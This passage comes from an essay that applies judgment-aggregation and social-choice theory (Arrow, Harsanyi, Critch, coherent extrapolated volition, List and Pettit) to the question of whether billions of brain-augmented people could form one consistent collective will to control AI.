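Nehring thinks overriding everyone may sometimes be justified. Suppose two people are considering an investment that returns ten times the stake if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One puts the chances of the events at 90% and 10%, and the other at 10% and 90%. Each sees a 9% chance of success and expects to lose money. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50% and 50%, which implies a 25% chance of success and an expected profit. Nehring argues that if the money is their own, they shouldn't invest, because that would override what both of them want for themselves. If they are trustees for a child, their own wishes carry no weight. Their estimates are only evidence, and the 25% figure may be the better summary of it.

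People who vote on their own city's power grid are in much the same position as the investors. When they vote on what AI may do to people without implants, or to later generations, they are closer to trustees. A premise-based rule is then easier to defend, though no longer on the grounds that the voters will want the outcome.

### The order of the questions

The group could also vote on its questions one at a time and treat every earlier decision as binding, but the result would then depend on the order of the questions. If Ana, Ben and Carla vote on safety and then on benefit, they accept both and have to deploy the system. If they vote on safety and then on deployment, they accept that the system is safe but refuse to deploy it, so they have to conclude that it isn't beneficial. If they vote on benefit and then on deployment, they have to conclude that it isn't safe.

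Of the six possible orders, two lead to exactly Ana's set of views, two to Ben's and two to Carla's. Whoever sets the order therefore chooses which member's views the group adopts, and the AI deploys the system under only two of the six orders. Often nobody would set the order deliberately. An accident might force an early vote on safety, or a budget deadline might force one on deployment. Two populations with identical views could end up with opposite policies because they voted on the questions in different orders.

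Slavkovik describes a rule that accepts judgments in descending order of support, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. In the deploy example, three judgments tie for the most support, so the rule branches and returns all three members' views as equally good results.

The premise-based rule requires a similar choice about which questions count as reasons. The choice seems obvious for the power grid, but Dietrich and List point out that it may not be in a complex system such as the economy or the climate, where every variable is connected to others and none is clearly more basic.

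### The nearest consistent view

A distance-based rule looks for the consistent set of judgments that is closest to the members' own. The usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of propositions on which two sets of judgments differ. Ana and Ben differ on benefit and on deployment, so the distance between them is 2. If *d*(*J*, *Jᵢ*) is the distance between a candidate set *J* and member *i*'s judgments, the rule picks the consistent *J* with the smallest total, Σ *d*(*J*, *Jᵢ*). There are four candidates:

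| Candidate | Distance to Ana | Distance to Ben | Distance to Carla | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, beneficial, deploy | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Safe, not beneficial, don't deploy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not safe, beneficial, don't deploy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Not safe, not beneficial, don't deploy | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The first three tie, so the rule still doesn't settle whether the AI should deploy the system. In a large population an exact tie is unlikely. Suppose 60% of people think the system safe, 55% think it beneficial and 70% oppose deploying it. The nearest consistent view overturns the smallest of these majorities, so the collective judges the system safe but not beneficial and doesn't deploy it. This seems a sensible compromise, and the rule also works well in the case with three conditions. There, deploying the system would have a total distance of 6 and each member's own view only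 4, so the AI leaves the system off. Nehring warns that the rule can still override a unanimous view under other tests.

The result depends on how the group measures distance, and the members' opinions don't show which measure is right. If a disagreement about deployment counts double, Ana's view is eliminated and the AI doesn't deploy the system, although Ben's and Carla's reasons remain tied. Slavkovik also describes the geodesic distance, which counts steps between consistent views. One view lies between two others if it includes every judgment they share, and two views are one step apart if no other consistent view lies between them. Ben and Carla agree only on not deploying the system. The fourth candidate shares that judgment, so it lies between their views and they are two steps apart. No other consistent view lies between Ana's and Ben's, or between Ana's and Carla's, so Ana's view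 is one step from each. Its total distance is 2, compared with 3 for Ben's and for Carla's, and the AI deploys the system.

Distance-based rules give up systematicity because votes on one question can change the answer to another. In Nehring's example, seven judges award damages only if the defendant had a duty of care and was negligent. At first they deny the duty by four votes to three and find negligence by four to three. Then two judges change their minds about the duty, so five of the seven now affirm it. Five judges still oppose damages, so the majorities contradict one another. Nehring's rule picks the consistent set whose least-supported judgment has the most support, which here reverses the finding of negligence. The Hamming distance gives the same result. No judge has changed their view of negligence, and Nehring calls the new finding "merely a post-hoc rationalization". Similarly,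 an AI could drop the judgment that a system is beneficial because people had become more confident that it was safe.

The Hamming rule can also take a lot of computation. Forty independent yes-or-no reasons allow about a trillion consistent views. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) proves that finding the nearest one is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Premise-based and threshold rules are easy to compute. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of connected questions, because the Hamming rule needs only the vote totals, however many people vote. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2024) presents exact algorithms that handle much larger problems than earlier ones could. Checking the answer is a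 harder problem for a collective that is supposed to control AI. Anyone can confirm that an announced set of judgments is consistent, but confirming that no other consistent set is closer may be as hard as finding it, so members might have to trust an AI to tell them what they had decided.

### Supermajorities, single deciders and specialists

A group can keep systematicity if it is willing to leave questions open. In the deploy example, any threshold above two-thirds prevents a contradiction. If more than two-thirds of the members accepted each of "safe", "beneficial" and "don't deploy", fewer than a third would be missing from each majority, so at least one person would belong to all three and hold contradictory views. With ten reasons instead of two, the threshold would have to be above ten-elevenths, or about 91%.

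Requiring a supermajority can leave questions undecided. Ana, Ben and Carla reach no collective judgment, since none of their judgments has more than two-thirds support. A larger group might decide some questions and not others. Suppose the threshold is 70%, three-quarters of the members think the system is safe, three-quarters think it is beneficial and half think it is both. The group judges that the system is safe and that it is beneficial, but reaches no judgment on deploying it, even though everyone accepts that a safe and beneficial system should be deployed. If the AI draws that conclusion itself, it acts on something half the members reject. If it waits, the old system keeps running, and someone must have chosen that default beforehand.

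The group could require the AI to accept whatever follows from the collective's judgments. List reports that, if the other conditions stay in place and the group never overrules a unanimous judgment, the only voting rules that meet this requirement are oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group accepts exactly those judgments that every member of a fixed set accepts. If everyone must count equally, that set is the whole population, and any one of eight billion people can block any judgment.

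Letting one member decide removes both the contradictions and the cases where the group gives no answer. If Ana decides, the AI deploys the system, and if Ben or Carla decides, it doesn't. The decisions are as consistent as the person who makes them, but the rule gives up anonymity and the decision is no longer collective.

A group can also divide the reasons among specialists. But if Ben decides whether the system is safe and Carla decides whether it is beneficial, the AI deploys the system even though both of them oppose deploying it. Nehring proves that whenever two of the reasons go to sets of experts with no member in common, the group may act against the wishes of everyone in it.

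### When majority voting works anyway

The remaining option is to keep majority voting and drop universal domain, the requirement that the rule work for every combination of views. Majority voting is consistent if the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. List calls this condition unidimensional alignment.

Ana, Ben and Carla can't form such a line, because each is alone on one judgment and so would have to stand at an end. Carla is the only one who rejects "safe", Ben is the only one who rejects "beneficial", and Ana is the only one who accepts "deploy". If Carla also judged the system not beneficial, they could stand in the order Ana, Ben, Carla. Majorities would then judge the system safe but not beneficial and reject deployment, which is Ben's view.

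This works because a judgment needs the support of the person in the middle to win a majority. Majority voting therefore reproduces that person's views, so the group's judgments are consistent if that person's are. The person in the middle isn't a dictator, because someone else may take that place when opinions change.

Dietrich and List extend the idea to numbers. A group's estimates are comonotonic if, for any two members, one's estimates are at least as high as the other's on every variable. The same person then gives the median estimate of every variable, so the medians are consistent. Their three economists don't meet this condition, because Expert 3 has the median estimates of output per worker and the number of workers, but Expert 1 has the median estimate of GDP. Unidimensional alignment also makes the medians consistent, and it is less strict because, when the people are put in order,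 their estimates may rise on some variables and fall on others.

For alignment to guarantee that an augmented population was consistent, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Each person's own judgments are consistent.
2. For each set of connected questions, one line-up of the whole population fits every question in the set.
3. On each of those questions there is a single dividing point, with everyone who says yes on one side and everyone who says no on the other.
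4. No vote is tied.

People wouldn't have to agree, and nobody would need to know the order. The dividing point could differ from question to question, and unrelated sets of questions could have different orders. But the second and third conditions are strict. In the deploy example, a population of billions fails them if it includes even one person with each of Ana's, Ben's and Carla's views. Majority voting can still be consistent if the people who don't fit the order are too few to change any majority. The more connected questions the population has to settle, the more ways there are for someone not to fit.

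No decision procedure can make people's opinions line up. List suggests that discussion before a vote may bring them closer to a line, though deep disagreements could remain. AI extensions might do this more reliably by nudging users towards compatible views, but the AI would then be shaping the will it is supposed to obey.

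## Whether the collective would have stable goals

Even if the augmented population finds a rule that keeps its judgments consistent, it still has to decide what it wants AI to do. Majorities can contradict one another about goals as well as facts.

### Going round in a circle

Ana, Ben and Carla have to choose the main research goal for their AI. It can work on curing diseases, on cheap clean energy or on settling other planets.

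| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | medicine | energy | space |
| Ben | energy | space | medicine |
| Carla | space | medicine | energy |

Ana, Ben and Carla each have a clear ranking. But Ana and Carla prefer medicine to energy, Ana and Ben prefer energy to space, and Ben and Carla prefer space to medicine. Whichever of these goals the AI pursues, a majority would prefer a different one.

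An AI that obeyed every majority could waste everything it had on changing goals. Suppose it is working on medicine, and each change of goal costs 1% of the remaining research budget. Somebody proposes space instead, and Ben and Carla think the change is worth the cost. Somebody then proposes energy, which Ana and Ben prefer to space, and after that medicine, which Ana and Carla prefer to energy. The AI is now working on medicine again with about 97% of its budget, and all three people would rather it had never switched. After 23 of these cycles, about half of the budget is gone.

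People who expected this could agree not to reopen the question for ten years. That would stop the waste, but the AI would then spend those years pursuing whatever goal it had when they agreed, against the wishes of two people out of three.

Majority preferences don't always form a cycle. Three people can rank three goals in 216 ways (6 × 6 × 6), and 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a cycle in a very large population is about 8.8%, and it rises with the number of options. A population that set goals for AI would have many more than three options, but these figures are only a rough guide because real preferences aren't random.

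### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Arrow's theorem shows that with three or more options, every rule for combining rankings, not just majority voting, breaks at least one of his conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), some political scientists have concluded from this that "the will of the people" is an illusion. That goes too far, because the theorem applies only if all the conditions are reasonable and the rule has nothing but rankings to work with.

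A rule doesn't have to work for every combination of rankings if people's preferences have a common structure, like the line-up that keeps majority judgments consistent. Suppose the question is how fast to develop AI, and everyone has a favorite speed and likes other speeds less the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority preferences then never cycle if the number of voters is odd. The encyclopedia also cites evidence that discussion sometimes moves people towards such a structure. But most choices between goals for AI are more like choosing among medicine, energy and space, which have no obvious order along a line.

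Requiring less coherence in the collective ranking doesn't help much. If the collective's strict preferences can't cycle but its ties needn't be consistent, the only rules left are again oligarchies, in which each member of a fixed group has a veto.

The usual solution is to let the collective ranking of two options also depend on how people rank the other options. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) recommends methods from voting theory for training AI on the views of people who disagree, and gives an example of what such methods leave open. In the example, 23 voters rank three options. Four rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and three well-known voting rules break this cycle differently.

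| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | An option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its voters' next choices count instead. | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | The group ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle. | B, C, A |

Each rule produces a ranking without cycles, so an AI could follow any of them consistently. But each rule produces a different winner, and the votes don't determine which rule to use.

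### Adding up how much people care

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. A brain interface might supply that information, and a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows how a group could use it.

Harsanyi measured strength of preference with gambles. Suppose Ana gives medicine a utility of 10, energy 6 and space 0. This means that she is indifferent between energy for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of medicine and a 40% chance of space. In the version that Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out, each person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The theorem makes three assumptions:

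1. Every member ranks gambles by expected utility, and they all agree on the probabilities.
2. The group ranks gambles by expected utility too.
3. If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

*W* = *a*₁*U*₁ + *a*₂*U*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ

The group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices. This is because the group's utility depends only on the members' utilities, and mixing two gambles mixes the expected utilities of the group and all its members in the same proportions. Only a weighted sum plus a constant preserves every such mixture. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can all be zero or positive.

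This solves the problem of cycles, because numbers can't go round in a circle. It also shows how much depends on the weights:

| | Medicine | Energy | Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Carla | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total with equal weights | 13 | **16** | 14 |
| Total with Ana's weight doubled | **23** | 22 | 14 |
| Total with Carla's weight doubled | 16 | 16 | **24** |

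Giving people equal weight has no meaning until someone chooses a unit for each person's utilities. Gambles fix only the proportions between one person's utilities, so Ana's preferences would be the same if her numbers were 20, 12 and 0. The table uses a scale from 0 to 10 for everybody, which means that someone who barely cares what AI works on counts as much as someone who will die without a cure. An implant could measure how strongly Ana's and Ben's brains respond to each option, but someone would still have to decide how much of Ana's response equals how much of Ben's. Arrow thought that adding up different people's utilities made no sense.

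The theorem also doesn't keep the weights fixed over time. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* points out that it deals with a single set of individual preferences. If Carla changes her mind next year, the group can meet all of Harsanyi's assumptions with completely different weights. The economist Amartya Sen objected to this, and wanted weights that didn't depend on people's particular utilities. Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers changing preferences. With a further condition that treats everyone alike, this approach can give equal weights, but only once people's utilities are in comparable units.

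Sen and the economist John Weymark also argued that Harsanyi hadn't shown that these utilities measure well-being. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi. The dispute matters a lot for ethics. It matters less for a population that only wants AI to carry out its preferences, though that population would still need the weights.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

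Harsanyi assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. People who steer AI won't, and a group that disagrees about them can't always both follow its members' unanimous preferences and have one consistent set of beliefs and goals.

Suppose Ana objects on principle to AI making treatment decisions in hospitals, and Ben wants AI to make all of them. Under the current compromise, AI recommends treatments and a doctor has to approve them. Somebody proposes a trial to settle the matter permanently. If AI does better than the doctors, it will make all the decisions, and if it does worse, hospitals will stop using it. Ana is 90% sure that AI will do worse, and Ben is 90% sure that it will do better. Each assigns a utility of 1 to getting their way, 0.6 to the compromise and 0 to losing.

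Ana and Ben both expect a utility of 0.9 from the trial, so both vote for it, but only one of them can be right about its likely outcome. With equal weights, the compromise has a total utility of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The trial has a total of 1 whoever wins, so an agent that maximized the total would reject it whatever the agent believed about AI's medical skill. To choose the trial, the agent would have to give one of them more than 60% of the weight and also think that person's prediction is the more likely one.

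Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, considered a group that forms its beliefs only from its members' beliefs and its values only from their values. They required the group to accept any belief that all members share, and never to choose an act when every member thinks another is better. They proved that a group can meet these conditions only if one person's beliefs always become the group's. The economist Philippe Mongin proved further results of this kind in 1995. According to his obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, he later used the term "spurious unanimity" for agreement on an act that rests on conflicting beliefs, as when two sides go to war because each is confident of winning.

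A group can avoid this problem by following Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule, which requires it to respect unanimous preferences only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs.

Another difficulty with averaging beliefs is that the collective's belief depends on whether the AI averages before or after people take in new evidence. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that a system is safe and Ben is 50% sure. A test then gives a result that is nine times as likely if the system is unsafe. If the AI averages their beliefs before the test, it starts at 70% and falls to about 21% after the result. If it waits until Ana and Ben have taken in the result, they are at 50% and 10%, and the average is 30%.

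Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows how to avoid this. The group adds up utilities as before, but multiplies beliefs instead of adding them. For Ana and Ben, this means taking the square root of 0.9 × 0.5 for "safe" and of 0.1 × 0.5 for "unsafe", then scaling the two results so that they add up to 1. The group's probability of "safe" starts at 75% and ends at 25%, no matter when the AI asks. Dietrich proves that, among rules that meet some minimal conditions on continuity and unanimity, only rules of this type make a group fully rational, both at each moment and as it learns.

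A population that adopted such a rule could have stable goals, with fixed weights and sensible beliefs, but its AI would cancel the hospital trial that both Ana and Ben had voted for.

### Goals that follow the best forecaster

The alternative is to respect unanimity even when it is spurious, and to judge each act by what each person expects from it. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out which policies would then be Pareto optimal for a jointly owned machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for another, with each owner judging by their own beliefs.

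In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's camera and a 10% chance that it will look green, and Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always splits the cake in half, they get 20 each. But they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, so they both prefer this policy.

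A robot with fixed weights for Alice and Bob can't carry out the bet on the color. If Alice's weight is above two-thirds, the robot gives her the cake whatever color it sees. If her weight is below one-third, it always gives Bob the cake, and in between it always splits the cake. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two of these choices tie. Critch proves that every policy such a robot could follow, even at a tie, is worse than the bet for at least one of them.

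His main theorem describes what the robot has to do instead. It uses each person's own beliefs to estimate how well an action serves that person, and it keeps adjusting the weights:

new weight of person *j* ∝ starting weight of *j* × probability that *j* gave to what the robot has observed

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the ratio of their new weights is 0.5 × 0.9 to 0.5 × 0.1, or 9:1. Alice now has 90% of the weight, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so she gets the cake. If they had made the same predictions about a second, independent observation and it also favored Alice, the ratio would be 81:1.

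If people agree about the probabilities, every weight is multiplied by the same number, so the proportions never change and Harsanyi's formula applies. If they disagree, small differences can add up to large changes in the weights. Suppose one person thinks an event has a 51% chance each time, another thinks 49%, and the first is right. Their weights would move from 50:50 to 90:10 in the first person's favor after about 2,700 observations on average, which an AI might make in a second.

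The theorem also covers larger groups. Suppose a tenth of the world's people give an event a 90% chance, everyone else gives it 10%, and all start with equal weights. If the event happens, that tenth will have half the total weight. If the same happens with a second event, their share rises to nine-tenths. They gained this weight by forecasting well, which doesn't make their goals any better. A group that accurately predicts how AI will develop may still want to use it for something most people would hate.

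Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and tested it in a grid world, a simulation where an agent moves between squares. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always worked. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. When moves always worked, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. Each successful move had multiplied the second owner's weight, relative to the first owner's, by 0.8, so by then it had fallen to about 17% of its starting value. In a world where moves could fail, the first one did. The first owner had believed this was impossible, so that owner's weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could raise it again.

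Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each step by running 100 simulations from each position. In the first test, the second owner's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned. They warn that people in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. With billions of owners, many would lose, and if they could vote to reset the weights, nobody could rely on the original deal.

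Critch's machine is still a coherent agent. He shows that it behaves exactly like a single agent that is unsure which owner's outlook is correct and learns from what it sees. Nobody can lead it through a cycle of choices. The owners accepted its policy at the start, but whose wishes it serves changes as it learns. Its efficiency is also questionable, because the cake bet is another case of spurious unanimity. Whatever color the camera reports, Alice and Bob get a total of 30, when they could have had 40 by sharing.

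Critch acknowledges the theorem's limits. It assumes that the owners know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and it doesn't ensure that they report their beliefs honestly or that each does better than they would without the deal. It also doesn't determine the starting weights, so a machine that serves one owner and ignores the other is Pareto optimal too.

### Would better-informed people want the same things?

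The problems so far all come from disagreement among the members. Musk could reply that augmented people will disagree less, because they will know more and think better. The most developed version of this hope, which predates Neuralink, is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up together for longer.

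Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred wants the diamond, so a helpful person would give him box B. Similarly, the AI he proposes would work out what each person would want if they knew more, had more time to think and understood themselves better, and then act where these wishes agree.

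The amount of agreement depends on how many people share a wish and how strongly and clearly they hold it. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would give less weight to wishes that it couldn't predict, that contradicted themselves, or that would be hard to explain to the person as they are now. If too little was left after that, it was supposed to ask a programmer or shut down safely.

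Many disputes about goals are partly disputes about facts. Someone who opposes an AI system because they think it will fail may support it once they have seen it work. If everyone learned the same facts and came to trust the same evidence, their probabilities would move closer together. Spurious unanimity would become rarer, Critch's weights would move more slowly, and in the end Harsanyi's theorem would apply. People might also drop some goals after hearing arguments that were new to them.

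Shared beliefs don't produce shared goals. In a later Arbital article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that all humans are implicitly asking the same moral questions. The online essay *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a mathematical game. It is hard to think of a fact that would make either adopt the other's goal.

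Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave alone matters on which people disagree. If nearly everyone wants to survive but people disagree about pizza toppings, it should protect them from extinction and let them choose their own toppings. This is sensible for individual choices but works less well when everyone has to live with one decision. If the AI doesn't release the microbe into the oceans because people disagree, those who opposed the release get their way.

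He also considers a person who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions. He suggests you could still help this person by letting them choose from all three at once. But if Ana, Ben and Carla choose from all three research goals at once, each goal gets one vote.

The problem of choosing weights also arises here, because strong wishes can outweigh weak ones only if the AI can compare wishes between people. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, another online essay, argues that the builders should accept a weighted sum and give up any separate concern for equality, but the weights would still have to be chosen. A reader's comment on the Arbital page lists five possibilities. The AI could weight living people equally, include every creature whose wishes it can work out, weight people by their current influence, count everyone who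 has ever lived, or count the people who would have lived in the future. Each option has some merit, and they could lead to very different futures.

Some wishes might be coherent but terrible. Yudkowsky imagines a case in which 90% of people, however well informed, would want a world where they could own and hurt artificial people. His solution is to let the project's contributors vote on whether to carry out humanity's extrapolated will. That might prevent a disaster, but it gives them a veto over everyone else.

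A small minority could be dangerous too. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection from Thomas Cederborg about negotiations in which one person chosen at random decides everything if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If everyone else wants the same good future, failed talks are worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so they would give the 1% the entire future in return for not being harmed.

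The result may also depend on the first definition of what people "would want", which the AI needs before it can ask them for a better one. Yudkowsky allows that different reasonable definitions may lead to different final answers, each best by its own standard. The programmers choose the first definition, so they would have some influence over the outcome even if they tried hard not to.

### What augmentation would add

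Augmentation could help people agree about some facts, but Musk's proposal assumes that they agree about goals. A good interface and a capable AI system might help people know more and think faster without necessarily making them more like the people they wish they were. People with separate AI extensions also wouldn't be growing up together in any useful sense. If Ana's extension acts on her will, it might find better arguments for medicine while Carla's finds better arguments for space. Both women would be better informed, but they could disagree more than before.

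Musk can't simply borrow Yudkowsky's proposal either, because he wanted the collective will to make AI safe, and the proposal needs a safe AI to find out what the collective will is. That AI has to work out what people would want under ideal conditions. The Arbital page therefore recommends the proposal only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated goal, and not for the first advanced AI they make.

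More recent work on the idea hasn't settled how to combine people's wishes. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) defines the "will of humanity" as every person's considered preferences about all possible futures, and proposes storing it in a giant table with a row for each person. The paper acknowledges that getting a single decision out of the table requires an aggregation function, but takes no firm position on which one is right. Brain interfaces might fill in the table faster and in more detail, but the AI couldn't act on it until somebody had chosen the function.

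## When a collection of people counts as one agent

Suppose somebody has chosen the function that turns the wills of billions of augmented humans into consistent instructions for an AI. Those instructions might come from one agent, or they might just be the result of a count. Musk's phrase "we are the AI, collectively" implies that they come from one agent. If he is right, the collective could notice that its AI was going wrong, want to correct it and try to do so. If he isn't, only individuals can do these things, and safety depends on how billions of them behave towards one another.

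### Beliefs, goals and action

List and Pettit's theory of group agents, published in a 2011 book, starts from a definition of an agent that isn't specific to groups. As List explains in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an agent has states that represent how things are and states that represent how it would like them to be, and it can act on its surroundings accordingly.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) thinks we can interpret even a thermostat as an agent, since it registers a room's temperature, has a target temperature, and turns the heating on or off to reach that target.

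The definition doesn't require an agent to have a brain. Economists explain what a firm does by assuming that it wants profit and has beliefs about its market, and political scientists have modeled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List argues that we should take these descriptions literally, because social scientists can't make sense of firms and states without ascribing beliefs and goals to them. If a science can't explain something without assuming that it has a certain property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property, and physicists believe in electromagnetic fields on the same grounds.

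The argument doesn't cover every group. Ascribing goals to all the pedestrians on a street explains nothing that their individual goals don't. Workers on strike, or friends who carry a sofa downstairs, do act together, but List thinks the agents are still the individuals. Applied to an augmented population, the test gives different answers for different arrangements:

| Collection | Beliefs | Goals | Does it act on them? |
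|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians in a stampede | each person's own | each person's own | no, only the individuals act |
| A ferry company | its records and reports | profit, a timetable | yes, through managers and crews |
| Augmented humans under separate control | each person's own | each person's own | no, each AI extension acts for one person |
| Augmented humans who vote on each question separately | majority views, which may conflict | majority goals, which may go in a circle | only while the votes don't conflict |
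| Augmented humans with a rule that keeps their views and goals consistent | what the rule produces | what the rule produces | yes, if every AI extension complies |

A faster connection doesn't move a population from the table's third row to its last. The telephone network links billions of people, and they haven't become one agent. Disagreement doesn't rule out agency. List accepts that a group agent's members may have deep and lasting conflicts about what it should do, as long as outsiders still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behavior.

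The distinction also affects who can be blamed when something goes wrong. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual was held legally responsible in proportion to the harm. List thinks we can blame the company itself, whereas a crowd in an accidental stampede is too loosely connected to blame. He holds members of a group agent responsible for the parts they knowingly played in carrying out its acts, authorizing them or designing the organization. If an augmented population voted for something disastrous, each of billions of people would have played a tiny part in authorizing it. None of them could have changed the result alone unless the margin was a vote or two.

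### A mind of its own

The impossibility theorems show that a group can contradict itself if it settles each proposition by a separate vote. List and Pettit infer that a group agent needs attitudes that don't simply follow its members' majority views.

Their alternative is a condition they call holistic supervenience. According to a review of their book, *Group Agency*, it means that the members' attitudes on all the propositions, taken together, determine the group's attitudes on all of them. The group can't change its mind unless some member does, but how everyone voted on one question may not reveal what the group thinks about it.

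The premise-based rule, for example, led Ana, Ben and Carla's group to deploy the power grid system although only Ana was in favor. If Ben and Carla had both thought the system neither safe nor beneficial, the group would have rejected it, even though the votes on deployment would have been the same. With a third condition for deployment, the group can even deploy a system that all three oppose. The group then has an intention that none of its members has. List and Pettit accept this and say that a group agent has to develop "a mind of its own".

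Musk needs the collective to be unified and its decisions to follow what people want, but it can't always do both. A population that overrides its majorities to stay consistent is a better candidate for being an agent, but it will sometimes do what most of its members voted against.

Pettit says that group agents are "made, not born". The philosopher Townsend explains that Pettit is rejecting an older idea that some force above the members animates them and turns them into one agent. Pettit traces this idea to Hegel's influence and finds such a force mysterious. He thinks people make a group agent by organizing how they reach judgments, for example by agreeing to derive their conclusions from reasons they have already accepted. Townsend asks who makes the agent. If billions of people link their brains, somebody still has to design the agent, and the collective can't do it because it doesn't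 exist yet.

*What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* (Flanagan, 2017) describes List and Pettit's "straw-vote procedure", which gives the members more say. The group votes on each question, and if the results conflict, it lists the ways to restore consistency and votes on which to adopt. Ana, Ben and Carla could give up "safe", "beneficial" or "don't deploy". If each of them votes for the revision that matches their own views, each revision gets one vote. Flanagan also points out that with three or more possible revisions, the majority preferences among them may form a cycle. The procedure therefore works only when the second vote is easier to settle than the first.

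### Must a group agent be rational?

The economist Robert Sugden considered whether a group must be rational to be an agent in *Must Group Agents Be Rational?* (2012), his critical notice of the book. People contradict themselves all the time and are still agents, which is an obvious reason to doubt that groups must be rational. It seems unfair to hold a legislature to a higher standard.

List and Pettit's standard doesn't require a group's attitudes to be consistent at all times. They say we regard a group as an agent when we think "something is amiss" if its attitudes are inconsistent. Someone who has promised the same evening to two friends has made a mistake and needs to fix it, but a crowd whose members disagree has not. By this standard, an augmented population could contradict itself and still be an agent, as long as it had some way to notice and repair contradictions, though each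 repair would override a majority.

Flanagan accepts the theorems and draws the opposite conclusion from List and Pettit. He agrees that the group intentions people talk about can't all be both rational and determined by a rule such as majority vote. List and Pettit keep the rationality and conclude that some group intentions don't follow a rule. Flanagan keeps the rule, for this reason:

1. We usually learn what a person intends because the person tells us. A prime minister's spokesman can ask her, and she can answer without knowing anything about her neurons.
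2. A legislature can't speak for itself. Its spokesman has to look at how the members voted and apply the rule that turns votes into decisions.
3. So nobody can identify a group's intention except through a rule.
4. No acceptable rule guarantees that a group's intentions will fit its beliefs, so some group intentions are not fully rational.

Flanagan points out that people already talk this way. Lawyers say that the US Supreme Court decided the *Tidewater* case, even though a majority of the justices rejected each of the two grounds for the decision. But he keeps a minimal standard. He finds it hard to conceive of a circular intention, so a population whose majorities cycled among medicine, energy and space would not count as intending any of them.

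List could reply that we often infer what a company wants from what it does, as we do with animals. Flanagan thinks behavior alone can't reveal anything as specific as a decision to offer a particular contract. His argument is more convincing for an augmented population than for a company, because a company has managers who can notice that a policy makes no sense and change it. Ana could tell an AI that it had misunderstood her, but nobody could do this for the collective, because its will would be whatever the rule produced. Members could complain, but their complaints wouldn't show that the AI had misunderstood the collective, because people who lose a vote also complain.

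### Synchronized individuals

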